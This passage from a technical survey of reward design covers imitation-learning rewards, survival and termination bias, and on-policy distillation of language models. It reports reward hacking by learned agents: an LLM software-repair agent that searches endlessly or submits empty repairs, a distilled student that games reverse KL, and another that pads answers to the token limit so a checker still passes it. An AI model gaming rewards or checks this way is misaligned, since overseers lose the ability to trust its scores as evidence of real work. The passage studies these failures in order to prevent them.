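A recording also contains an order of events, which many similarity scores ignore. One popular method, optimal transport, weights all frames equally within the robot's video and within the demonstration. It then moves the weight from the robot's frames onto the demonstration's frames in the way that minimizes the total of weight moved times the distance between frames. The robot's reward at each step is the negative of that frame's share of the total.

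The calculation doesn't use the times of the frames. Huey, Wang and colleagues (*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, 2025) point out that a robot can therefore visit the demonstrated positions in reverse and earn the same reward, because every frame still has a match. On the packing line, a robot that takes cartons out of the box and puts them back on the belt could score as well as one that packs them.

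An older method, dynamic time warping, does match frames in order, but it lets any number of the robot's frames match one frame of the demonstration. A robot can then stop at an intermediate subgoal for most of the episode and still score well. A third method, TemporalOT, restricts optimal transport to frames at similar times, so it works only if the robot and the demonstrator move at about the same speed.

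Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, for "ordered coverage alignment", which multiplies the matches together in order. First, they convert the distance $d$ between the robot's frame at time $t$ and frame $j$ of the demonstration into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P_{t,j} = \exp\big(-\lambda\, d(o_t, \tilde o_j)\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the match weakens with distance. They then calculate how well the robot has covered the first $j$ frames, in order, by time $t$:

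$$C_{t,j} = \max\big(C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\big)$$

The first term preserves coverage from earlier steps. The second multiplies the coverage of all the preceding frames by the current match with frame $j$, so a good match counts for little if the robot has skipped what came before. With $n$ frames in the demonstration, the reward is

$$r_t = C_{t,n-1}\,P_{t,n}.$$

The final match has to hold at the current step, so the robot must stay in the final position to keep earning.

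For example, a demonstration might have three frames, in which the robot reaches, grips and lifts. Let $P$ be 0.9 when the robot is in the matching position and 0.1 otherwise. A robot that goes through the positions in order earns 0.009, 0.081 and 0.729, for a total of 0.819. In reverse order it earns 0.009 each time, or 0.027 in total. A robot that stays in any one position also earns 0.027, about 3% of the reward for doing the task.

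Huey and colleagues tested the rewards on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, with one video per task. They sped up the last four fifths of each video by five to ten times. The scores below measure how long the robot spent in a successful state, relative to an expert.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Subgoals reached within a set distance | 0.16 |
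| ORCA | 0.50 |

The plain similarity threshold in the fourth row beat all three frame-matching methods. It also beat ORCA at pushing a small object, where ORCA scored zero. On four simulated humanoid tasks, ORCA averaged 43.3 and TemporalOT averaged 6.55.

In these tests, the researchers trained with TemporalOT for the first half of training and ORCA for the second. On demonstrations at normal speed, the average score was 0.57 with the TemporalOT stage and 0.33 without it. On the humanoid, where TemporalOT mostly failed, ORCA did better without that stage, scoring 62.9.

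The preparation helps because ORCA is a soft gate that gives partial credit for a poor match. In one task, the robot had to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. Without the preparation, it pushed the bottle directly, because starting near the stick earned some of the credit for grasping it. Suppose skipping the stick reduces one match from 0.9 to 0.6, which lowers the final reward by a third. If the robot reaches the final position at step 30 of 100 instead of step 60, it collects that lower reward for 70 steps instead of 40 and earns 17% more in total.

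*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retested ORCA and found that its performance varied strongly between tasks. The paper attributes this to ORCA's tolerance of skipped frames and its long chain of multiplications. If every match is 0.95, multiplying them reduces coverage to 0.36 over 20 frames and to 0.006 over 100.

Liu and colleagues' own reward has no gate. A network learns from 100 videos per task to predict how far apart in time two frames are, and its prediction is negative if the frames are in reverse order. The robot is rewarded for the predicted progress from each frame to the next, so undoing progress lowers its total reward. With an added bonus for success, this method did best on nine of ten tasks. Without the bonus, the robots completed none of the tasks in 200,000 training steps, though they had begun to make progress.

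### Making step rewards depend on the outcome

A gate can also keep an agent from pursuing easy intermediate rewards at the expense of its final goal. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to repair software over at most 15 turns. The final reward was 10 for a repair that passed the tests and 0 for one that failed them. Submitting without changing anything scored −1, and never submitting scored −2. Each turn also earned up to 0.4 for correct formatting, a working tool call and the choice of tool.

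If the designer adds these up, an agent that searches the code for 15 turns and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4. An agent that submits a failed repair after five turns earns only 2. A successful repair would earn far more, but the model solved just 0.2% of the tasks before this training, so it almost never received that reward.

As expected from these numbers, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 steps of training with the simple sum, while the total reward kept rising. The model often repeated the search command "grep" until it ran out of turns.

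Sun and colleagues then counted the turn rewards only if the agent submitted a real change to the code. Under this rule, the agent that only searches earns −2. After 75 training steps, the model submitted in 93.8% of attempts but still solved only 0.2% of the tasks.

The model also changed the code in only 22.4% of attempts, compared with 19.6% before. The share of attempts that ended in an empty submission therefore rose from 28% to 71%. After the gate removed the reward for endless searching, the model switched to another trivial behaviour, the empty submission. This doesn't open the gate, but it scores −1 instead of −2, which is the easiest improvement available to a model that seldom produces a repair.

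The researchers also varied the gate. When it let every turn reward through, submissions and code changes both fell to zero after 75 steps. When it opened only for solved tasks, the model improved more slowly than when it opened for any submission, which suggests that the turn rewards were useful once the worst shortcut was removed.

### Comparing the learner with the reference

Other gates depend on how the learner compares with the reference at each step. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) switched off imitation wherever a robot's value estimates were higher for a different action than for the demonstrator's. This sped up learning, although results on longer tasks were mixed.

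In on-policy distillation, much of the student's text offers little to learn from. *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) found that at roughly 40–47% of tokens the student was confident and the teacher agreed. A natural gate keeps the tokens where the student is unsure, as measured by entropy. When half of the tokens were sampled by entropy, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 78.6% on a set of mathematics problems, against 76.7% when trained on every token. Peak memory fell from 72 to 38 gigabytes. With a tenth of the tokens, the score dropped to 70.8%.

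An entropy gate also discards tokens where the student is confident and wrong. Training on these tokens alone, fewer than 10% of the total, nearly matched training on all of them. Xu and colleagues therefore score each token by

$$s = h + \delta - h\delta,$$

where $h$ is the student's entropy and $\delta$ its divergence from the teacher, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. A confident mistake with $h = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.8$ scores 0.81, whereas entropy alone would give it 0.05. *Finding the Evidence* reports another gap in the entropy gate: it keeps the tokens where the student makes a decision but misses those that carry the supporting evidence.

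*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that changes the type of training signal but never withholds it. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a token with a negative reward becomes less likely, and the probability it loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If the student gives the right token very little probability, that token gains almost nothing.

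Suppose the student gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.001, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The wrong token's reward is log(0.05/0.9), or −2.89. The push on the right token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability, is proportional to 2.89 × 0.001 = 0.003. If the student instead minimises the forward KL to the teacher's distribution, the push is proportional to the teacher's probability for the right token minus the student's, 0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899.

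The gate sends each token to one of these two methods. With $P_T$ and $P_S$ for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token $y_t$, it applies forward KL when

$$P_T(y_t) - P_S(y_t) \le \tau$$

and the ordinary reward otherwise. The forward KL covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Setting $\tau$ to −1 gives ordinary on-policy distillation, and setting it to 1 applies forward KL everywhere. Jia and colleagues use 0, which sends about 40% of tokens to forward KL early in training and about 30% later.

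They trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, after a short or long period of ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter student's average single-attempt success rate across three mathematics competitions.

| Training | After short fine-tuning | After long fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 45.9% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| Forward KL at every token | 40.9% | 49.7% |
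| Gate at τ = 0 | 43.1% | 53.4% |

Ordinary distillation made the weaker student worse, which fits the explanation that the right token is rarely among that student's likely choices. The gate's lead over other improved versions of distillation is smaller. In a separate comparison after 60 training steps, the gate averaged 52.0%, compared with 51.6% for a method that uses the teacher's entropy to choose where to apply forward KL.

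With $\tau = -0.2$, the gate applies forward KL only to the fewer than 10% of tokens where the student is clearly overconfident. This clearly improved on ordinary distillation, but by less than $\tau = 0$ did. Applying forward KL only to tokens with a reward near zero worked better than the −0.2 setting. These tokens look uninformative because both models assign similar probabilities to the token the student chose, but the teacher's distribution can still show which alternatives are reasonable.

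In an appendix, Jia and colleagues report replacing forward KL with reverse KL behind the same gate. The student's entropy rose sharply and then fell almost to zero, and its reasoning got much worse. The share of tokens that met the gate's condition also dropped sharply, because most of what the student now wrote earned a positive reward. They call this reward hacking, since the student kept the reverse KL low by writing in a narrow way, without learning how the teacher reasons. They computed reverse KL over only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, so the result may not hold for the full vocabulary.

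### When every attempt earns nothing

A strict gate reduces the reward a trivial policy can get, but it also makes a learner less likely to get any reward. Suppose the packing robot is rewarded only if it matches the reference at ten steps in a row. If the states are independent, a robot that always waits succeeds in 2.8% of windows, and a robot that is right 90% of the time succeeds in 35%. If the designer requires 100 steps in a row, the waiting robot never succeeds in practice, but the more accurate one succeeds only about once in 38,000 windows.

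*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if the agent's code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and compares ten attempts at each problem. If an agent solves a problem 1% of the time, about 90% of its groups of ten contain no success to learn from. The method also penalises attempts that exceed a set number of steps. When every attempt in a group fails, this penalty can be the only difference between their rewards, and training then favours the shorter failures.

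A reward for the probability of a whole stored answer has the same problem when the answer is long, although the reward is never exactly zero. If the average log-probability per token is −1.29, a 200-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-112}$. Better reasoning that raised each token's log-probability by 0.01 would multiply this probability by about seven and still leave it near $10^{-111}$. The answer's log-probability would rise from −258 to −256, a difference that training can use.

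*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares these rewards on long answers, including mathematical proofs. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on proofs. A higher log-probability means the model predicts the stored proof better.

| Training | Average log-probability per token | Length of the reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 |
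| Probability of the whole answer | −1.286 | 470 |
| Mean of the token probabilities | −1.116 | 9 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 | 9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning | −1.113 | 5 |

The model learned almost nothing from the probability reward. The log-probability reward worked, but the model stopped reasoning. Only nine tokens remained, including formatting, and the final score was practically the same as for ordinary fine-tuning with no reasoning. A designer who wanted better reasoning would have to treat that score as the baseline to beat.

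The researchers found that in the untrained model, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the stored answer, so early training favoured shorter reasoning. Penalising short reasoning kept the text long but made the predictions worse. The researchers have no complete explanation for why the reasoning never recovered.

On mathematics problems with short answers, the reasoning did recover after an initial dip, and the choice of reward mattered less. When the Llama model always chose its most likely next token, it solved 43.3% of the problems after training on log-probability and 44.2% after training on probability. When it sampled tokens at random, it solved 34.7% and 41.4%, respectively. Log-probability heavily penalises a model that gives the right answer almost no chance, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers. Random sampling then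 picks a wrong one more often.

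## Rewards that make an agent linger or quit

Subtracting a constant from every reward is harmless only while all episodes have the same length. In many tasks the agent influences when the episode ends, because it can finish the job, fall over or trip an emergency stop. A language model that decides when to stop writing is in the same position. If the designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step, an episode of $T$ steps gains

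$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

A constant reward of $c$ per step, discounted by $\gamma$ over an episode of $T$ steps, adds up to $c/(1-\gamma) - \gamma^T c/(1-\gamma)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is equivalent to a penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$ when the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 0.1 per step therefore acts like a penalty of 10 for ending the episode, and subtracting a baseline of 0.70 per step acts like a reward of 70 for ending it.

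Positive rewards can create survival bias, an incentive to prolong an episode to collect more of them, while negative rewards can create termination bias, an incentive to end an episode early to avoid more of them. Both biases apply whether the episode ends in success or failure. Potential-based shaping avoids them because its terms cancel regardless of the episode's length.

### Stopping one step short of the goal

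Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out how an agent can exploit a positive reward. They imagined an ideal judge that pays $R$ when the agent takes the expert's action and 0 when it takes any other. The expert reaches the goal in $p$ steps, which ends the episode, so its return is

$$R_E = R \sum_{t=0}^{p-1} \gamma^t.$$

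A second agent copies the expert for $p-1$ steps and then alternates. It steps away from the goal and earns nothing, takes the expert's action to come back and earns $R$, then steps away again:

$$R_{\text{loop}} = R \left( \sum_{t=0}^{p-2} \gamma^t + \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{p+2j} \right)$$

The second sum is the loop, and it comes to $\gamma^p/(1-\gamma^2)$. The first $p-1$ rewards are identical, so what matters is whether the loop is worth more than the expert's last reward, $\gamma^{p-1} R$. Dividing both by $\gamma^{p-1} R$ gives the condition

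$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma^2 + \gamma \ge 1,$$

which holds whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.618. At 0.99, the loop is worth about 49.7 times the last step that the agent gives up. The length of the expert's path has dropped out, so the loop is just as tempting in a long task as in a short one. On the packing line, a robot could hold the last carton over its box, move it away and bring it back until someone switched it off.

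Now let the judge charge $R$ for every non-expert action. From the same point on, the loop earns

$$-\gamma^{p-1} R + \gamma^p R - \gamma^{p+1} R + \dots = -\frac{\gamma^{p-1}}{1+\gamma} R,$$

which is negative, while finishing the task still earns $+\gamma^{p-1} R$. The loop loses at every discount factor. But if the designer clamps this reward at zero, each $-R$ becomes 0, and the loop pays again.

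### How large a baseline stops the loop

The same calculation works for any baseline $b$. A match then pays $1-b$ and a mismatch $-b$, so the loop is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2) - b/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $1-b$ for finishing. Looping stops paying once

$$b > \frac{\gamma^2 + \gamma - 1}{\gamma^2 + \gamma},$$

which is about 0.492 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.415 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The judge that pays $R$ and charges $R$ corresponds to $b = 0.5$, with all rewards multiplied by $2R$, so it only just clears the threshold.

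This assumes that one correct step undoes each wrong one. Some mistakes let the agent repeat several correct steps. If every wrong step is followed by $k$ correct ones, the threshold becomes

$$b_k = \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^{k+1}} - \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

An agent gains more by finishing than by looping forever only if the baseline is high enough. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the baseline must exceed 0.66 if the loop has two correct steps for each wrong one, and 0.74 if it has three. The packing line's baseline of 0.70 therefore stops a robot from moving the last carton back and forth over the box. It does not stop a robot from repeatedly dropping the carton back on the belt if picking it up, carrying it and lowering it count as three correct steps. Jena and colleagues concluded that a reward of $\pm R$ always favours the expert's path, but their proof covers only loops with one correct step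 for each wrong one. With two correct steps for each wrong one, looping forever under that reward is worth about 33 times as much as taking the last step.

Raising the baseline further creates termination bias. A learner that matches the expert in a share $m$ of steps earns $m - b$ per step on average, so it loses reward by continuing while $m$ is below $b$. With a baseline of 0.70, a new packing robot that chooses uniformly among its four actions loses an average of 0.45 per step, or a discounted total of 45 over an endless episode at $\gamma = 0.99$. If it trips the emergency stop, it loses only 0.70, for a single mismatch. Even a robot that already agrees with the reference in 60% of states would lose 10 by continuing.

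The baseline must be high enough to make the best loop unprofitable and low enough for the learner to earn something by continuing. Early in training, there may be no value that meets both conditions.

### Learned judges and small grid worlds

In practice, a neural network usually scores how closely the agent's behavior matches the expert's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator to estimate the probability $D$ that a given state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. Designers commonly turn $D$ into a reward in one of three ways.

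| Reward | Sign | Value at $D = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | never negative | 0.69 |
| $\log D$ | never positive | −0.69 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | either ("neutral") | 0 |

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a fully trained discriminator can reward a detour. In its example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The agent goes back from the second state to the first once before reaching the goal. The discriminator converges to 1/2 for the move to the second state, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. Under the positive reward, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the detour earns 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

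Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode early. The other three tasks can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode either way. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table shows success rates over 60 attempts, 20 from each of three training runs.

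| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

With positive rewards, episodes ran to the time limit in every task, as expected from the looping argument. The constant penalty contains no information about the expert, but it was enough for the agent to solve Empty, where the only way to stop the penalties is to reach the goal. In GoToDoor, the agent trained with this penalty learned to open the nearest door.

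The neutral reward did best overall, although it beat the negative reward in GoToDoor by about two attempts in 60. Neutral rewards can still cause termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert, so neutral rewards start out mostly negative. Agents then often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

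### Paying for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues traced both biases to the convention that nothing after the end of an episode earns a reward. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward $r_{\text{abs}}$ for this state as it does for any other, so the last step is worth

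$$r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}.$$

If the expert finishes quickly, the absorbing state is common in the expert's data, so the agent gets a high reward for reaching it. If the expert never falls over, the state appears mostly in the agent's failures, so the reward is low.

In a test of the correction, a simulated robot arm had to reach for a block or push one block against another. Using the positive reward without the correction, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly once the correction was applied.

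Kostrikov and colleagues also showed how much a biased reward can achieve by itself. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward until it falls, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step earned a reward of 0.69. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and beat a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A designer who looked only at the robot's score might have wrongly concluded that the discriminator had taught it to hop.

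The main limit of the correction is that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. In GoToDoor, the agent gets the same continuation whether it opens the red door or a wrong one. If the absorbing state earns 0.1 per step, that continuation is worth 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which can easily outweigh a single low reward for opening the wrong door. The method's 26% success rate there is about the same as choosing a door at random. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which learned slowly, and this may explain some of the shortfall. They also note that a designer cannot always add a state to the environment.

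A designer who can tell success from failure can set the two continuations by hand, for example by treating every step after a success as a match and every step after a failure as a mismatch. With a baseline of 0.70 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent gets a bonus of 29.7 for finishing and a penalty of 69.3 for any other ending. It then never scores higher by looping instead of finishing, or by quitting instead of carrying on. But a robot that stays in the parking bay, matching the reference forever without working, still scores as well as one that finishes perfectly.

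### When staying up is the task

The neutral reward did much worse in a later comparison of eight reward shapes on six simulated control tasks (Wang, 2021, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*). The table gives scores for four of the shapes, where 1 is roughly the expert's level.

| Task | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | Neutral | $e^D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
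| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Wang suggested that survival bias may be less common, and termination bias more common, than people had thought. The choice of tasks explains much of this. In the first four tasks, a fall or similar failure ends the episode, so an incentive to keep going helps the agent learn. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, all episodes have the same length, and the sign of the reward made almost no difference.

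A positive reward can still be too high for behavior unlike the expert's. The reward $e^D$ ranges from 1 to 2.72, so an agent that merely stays up collects at least 37% of the maximum however little it resembles the expert. Using $D$ itself, which ranges from 0 to 1, worked better, and agents reached about the expert's level on most of the tasks. Results also depended on the training algorithm. The neutral reward worked well on BipedalWalker when Wang replaced PPO with TD3.

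### The same bias in 2026

Robotics researchers still have to correct for survival bias. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, with a reward learned from demonstrations. The reward is an action's log-probability under a policy that imitates the demonstrations, minus its log-probability under a uniform policy. It is positive for actions the demonstrator would take, and success ends the episode, so an agent could collect more reward by never completing the task.

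Their remedy is to put an upper bound on the reward and subtract it, which makes every reward negative. This suits tasks that end early only on success, such as Minigrid's Empty. The full method reached at least 90% success on five of six simulated tasks and raised the success rate on threading from 14% to 92%.

A language model that writes reward code can introduce the bias too. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for Minigrid tasks. One of its rewards for a larger version of DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With their discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward for walking forward forever is up to 2, twice Minigrid's maximum reward for reaching the goal.

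Wang and colleagues then ran short training trials, flagged any reward that was high while success stayed low, and asked the model to revise its code. Revision raised average success on this task from 58.3% to 97.6%. Success still reached 87.6% when the model received the trial results and a general list of common failures but not the specific warnings. The warnings can also be false alarms. On another task, success rose from 71% to 100% across three runs when the researchers turned them off.

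Ending an episode can change an agent's behaviour even when it carries no explicit penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert stops the robot when it goes wrong, and the robot is also meant to stay close to an earlier policy. The researchers set the reward for interventions to zero but still treated each one as the end of the episode. Each stop therefore cut off all the robot's future rewards, so it learned to avoid interventions above all else, abandoned the earlier policy and stopped succeeding at its task.

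They solved this by treating an intervention as a truncation. The episode still stops, but the training algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have received afterwards, instead of assuming zero. Likewise, if a simulator stops after 1,000 steps only to save computing time, recording that as a real ending teaches the agent a false value for its last state.

### Learning a backflip from a recording

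The best-known use of survival bias to a designer's advantage is *DeepMimic*, the motion-copying method of Peng and colleagues. Its imitation reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.65\, e^{-2 E_{\text{pose}}} + 0.1\, e^{-0.1 E_{\text{vel}}} + 0.15\, e^{-40 E_{\text{ends}}} + 0.1\, e^{-10 E_{\text{mass}}}$$

The four errors are sums of squared differences in joint angles, joint velocities, the positions of the hands and feet, and the position of the centre of mass. The reward at each step ranges from 0 to 1 for a perfect match, so every extra step adds reward unless the episode ends early.

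A character can therefore earn a substantial reward by standing still. Suppose each of its 12 joints is 0.2 radians (11 degrees) from the recording, and each joint in the recording is turning at 1 radian per second. The hands and feet are each 20 centimetres out of place, and the centre of mass is 10 centimetres out of place. The character earns 0.25 for its pose, 0.03 for velocity, almost nothing for its hands and feet, and 0.09 for its centre of mass. The total is 0.37.

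Peng and colleagues changed when episodes end and where they begin. Under early termination, the episode ends when a body part such as the torso or head touches the ground, and the character receives no reward for the remaining time. Early termination also improves the training data, which would otherwise consist largely of a character struggling on the ground.

Under reference state initialization, each episode starts at a random moment in the recording, sometimes in mid-air. A character that always starts on the ground has to learn a good jump before it can discover that a full rotation earns a high reward. Until it can land, jumping earns less than staying upright. Starting in mid-air lets it practise landing before it has learned to jump.

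The researchers removed each of these features in turn. During testing, they started every character from the same state and let the episode continue after a fall. A score of 1 is the maximum possible reward.

| Skill | No early termination | Always starts at the beginning | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.379 | 0.730 | 0.791 |
| Sideflip | 0.355 | 0.717 | 0.823 |
| Spinkick | 0.358 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
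| Walk | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

*Towards a virtual stuntman* (Robohub, 2018), by the same researchers, describes the behaviour behind these scores. Without early termination, the character fell and mimed the backflip on the ground, which still earned 38% of the maximum. When it always started at the beginning of the motion, it made a small hop backwards and never flipped. That hop scored 0.730, or 92% of what the character earned for a real backflip, so the score alone would not have revealed the failure. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the researchers saw consistent behaviour across several.

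In *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019) ended an episode as soon as the similarity reward for one step fell below a threshold, which they lowered gradually from 0.75 to 0.5. The standing character in the example scores 0.37, so its episode would end at once and it would collect no further reward. A high threshold keeps early training close to the recording, and lowering it later lets the character practise recovering from larger errors.

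### What humanoid robots use now

The main parts of this design remain standard. *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026) rewards a humanoid robot with exponentials of its tracking errors and ends the episode when the error at the ankles, wrists, feet or a chosen anchor point exceeds a threshold. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) ends an episode if the pelvis drifts more than 0.25 metres from its place in the recording, if the height of the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist is off by more than 0.25 metres, or if the robot's tilt differs from the recording's by more than about 47 degrees. A robot that imitated a standing motion while lying down would therefore lose its reward almost immediately.

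Researchers now choose starting points more selectively. Liao and colleagues divide a recording into one-second sections and start episodes more often in those where the robot has recently failed. They also sample some starting points uniformly so the robot keeps practising the easy parts. *Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Stochastic Motion Tokenization* also starts some episodes from an ordinary standing pose, so the robot learns to move from there into the recorded motion.

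Rewards for modern controllers also include penalties for jerky movements or high forces, which can bring back termination bias. If an agent early in training earns 0.05 per step for tracking and loses 0.20 in penalties, it gains by falling over and ending the episode. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) adds a survival reward to keep the robot from trying to end episodes early at the start of training. *ZEST* (2026) does the same with a constant reward at every step.

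The right size for that constant depends partly on the training algorithm. For a walking task without a reference motion, *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) uses settings designed for the FastSAC algorithm, which give the reward for staying alive ten times the weight it has in the PPO settings. The constant also raises the score for doing nothing. If a perfect imitator earns 1 for tracking and a standing robot earns 0.37, a survival reward of 0.5 raises the standing robot's share of the maximum from 37% to 58%.

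Another option is to penalize termination directly. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) gives termination a weight of −200 and gives weights of 5 to 10 to matching the body's overall position and rotation at key moments. By the formula at the start of this section, a penalty of 200 has about the same effect as a survival reward of 2 per step at $\gamma = 0.99$.

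Strict termination rules leave a robot little chance to learn to get up after a fall. *Stubborn* (2026) trains for recovery as well as tracking, and ends a failed episode only with a set probability. With the probability at zero, the robot had the lowest average joint error but seemed to favor simple, stable movements over the difficult parts of the recording. The researchers chose 0.005, which gives a fallen robot 200 steps on average to get up if the simulator applies the probability at every step.

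## Language models rewarded for matching a teacher

On-policy distillation rewards a student language model for matching a teacher, token by token, on text the student wrote itself. The student therefore influences which text the teacher scores, much as the packing robot could move to the parking bay, and matching the teacher is very easy on some kinds of text.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 prompts answered by a stronger model, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% through further fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute. In another experiment, fine-tuning a model partly on internal documents lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation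 with the original model as teacher brought the score back up to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

Thinking Machines called this reward "unhackable", but only "from the teacher model's point of view". The teacher scores each token given all the preceding text, including the student's mistakes. In the company's example, a student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the preceding text. If both models give that answer a probability of 0.99, its reward is log(0.99/0.99) = 0.

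### One student that improved and one that collapsed

Cui and colleagues compared a teacher-student pair for which this reward worked with one for which it failed. In the successful pair, both models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher, JustRL, was a copy of the student that had been improved by reinforcement learning. In the other pair, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the models' results on 90 problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions.

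| Model | Correct | Average length, in tokens | Responses cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
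| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student almost always wrote until it reached its limit of 8,192 tokens, although its teacher seldom did and never repeated itself severely. The student's accuracy still rose a little. The checker reads the last boxed whole number in a response, so a response can solve the problem, repeat the answer until it runs out of tokens and still pass.

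The loss and reward settled as smoothly in the failed run as in the successful one. In both runs, the trained student's responses were also likely under the initial student, so training had mostly amplified existing behaviour.

The successful runs support this reading. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 responses per problem from the initial student and from students trained by two teachers, JustRL and DeepScaleR. The trained students did much better on a single attempt, but their lead shrank with more attempts. After extra sampling and a manual check, the researchers found no problem that only the trained students could solve.

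The initial student solved 73 of the 90 problems at least once, and the two trained students solved 65 and 63. These totals exaggerate the loss, because only the initial student received extra attempts, and only on problems where it had fallen behind. The audit could still have found newly solvable problems, but it found none.

### Ranking responses before training

If distillation amplifies what the student already writes, a designer can check in advance which responses it will favour. Cui and colleagues sampled responses from each untrained student and calculated each token's distillation reward, which they call the teacher's advantage. They ranked the responses by average reward per token and divided them into ten equal groups.

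With the JustRL teacher, answers in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, length, truncation and repetition increased towards the top group, while correctness stayed close to zero. The fault was therefore visible before training began. Qwen3 teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters produced a similar pattern, so a larger teacher did not solve the problem.

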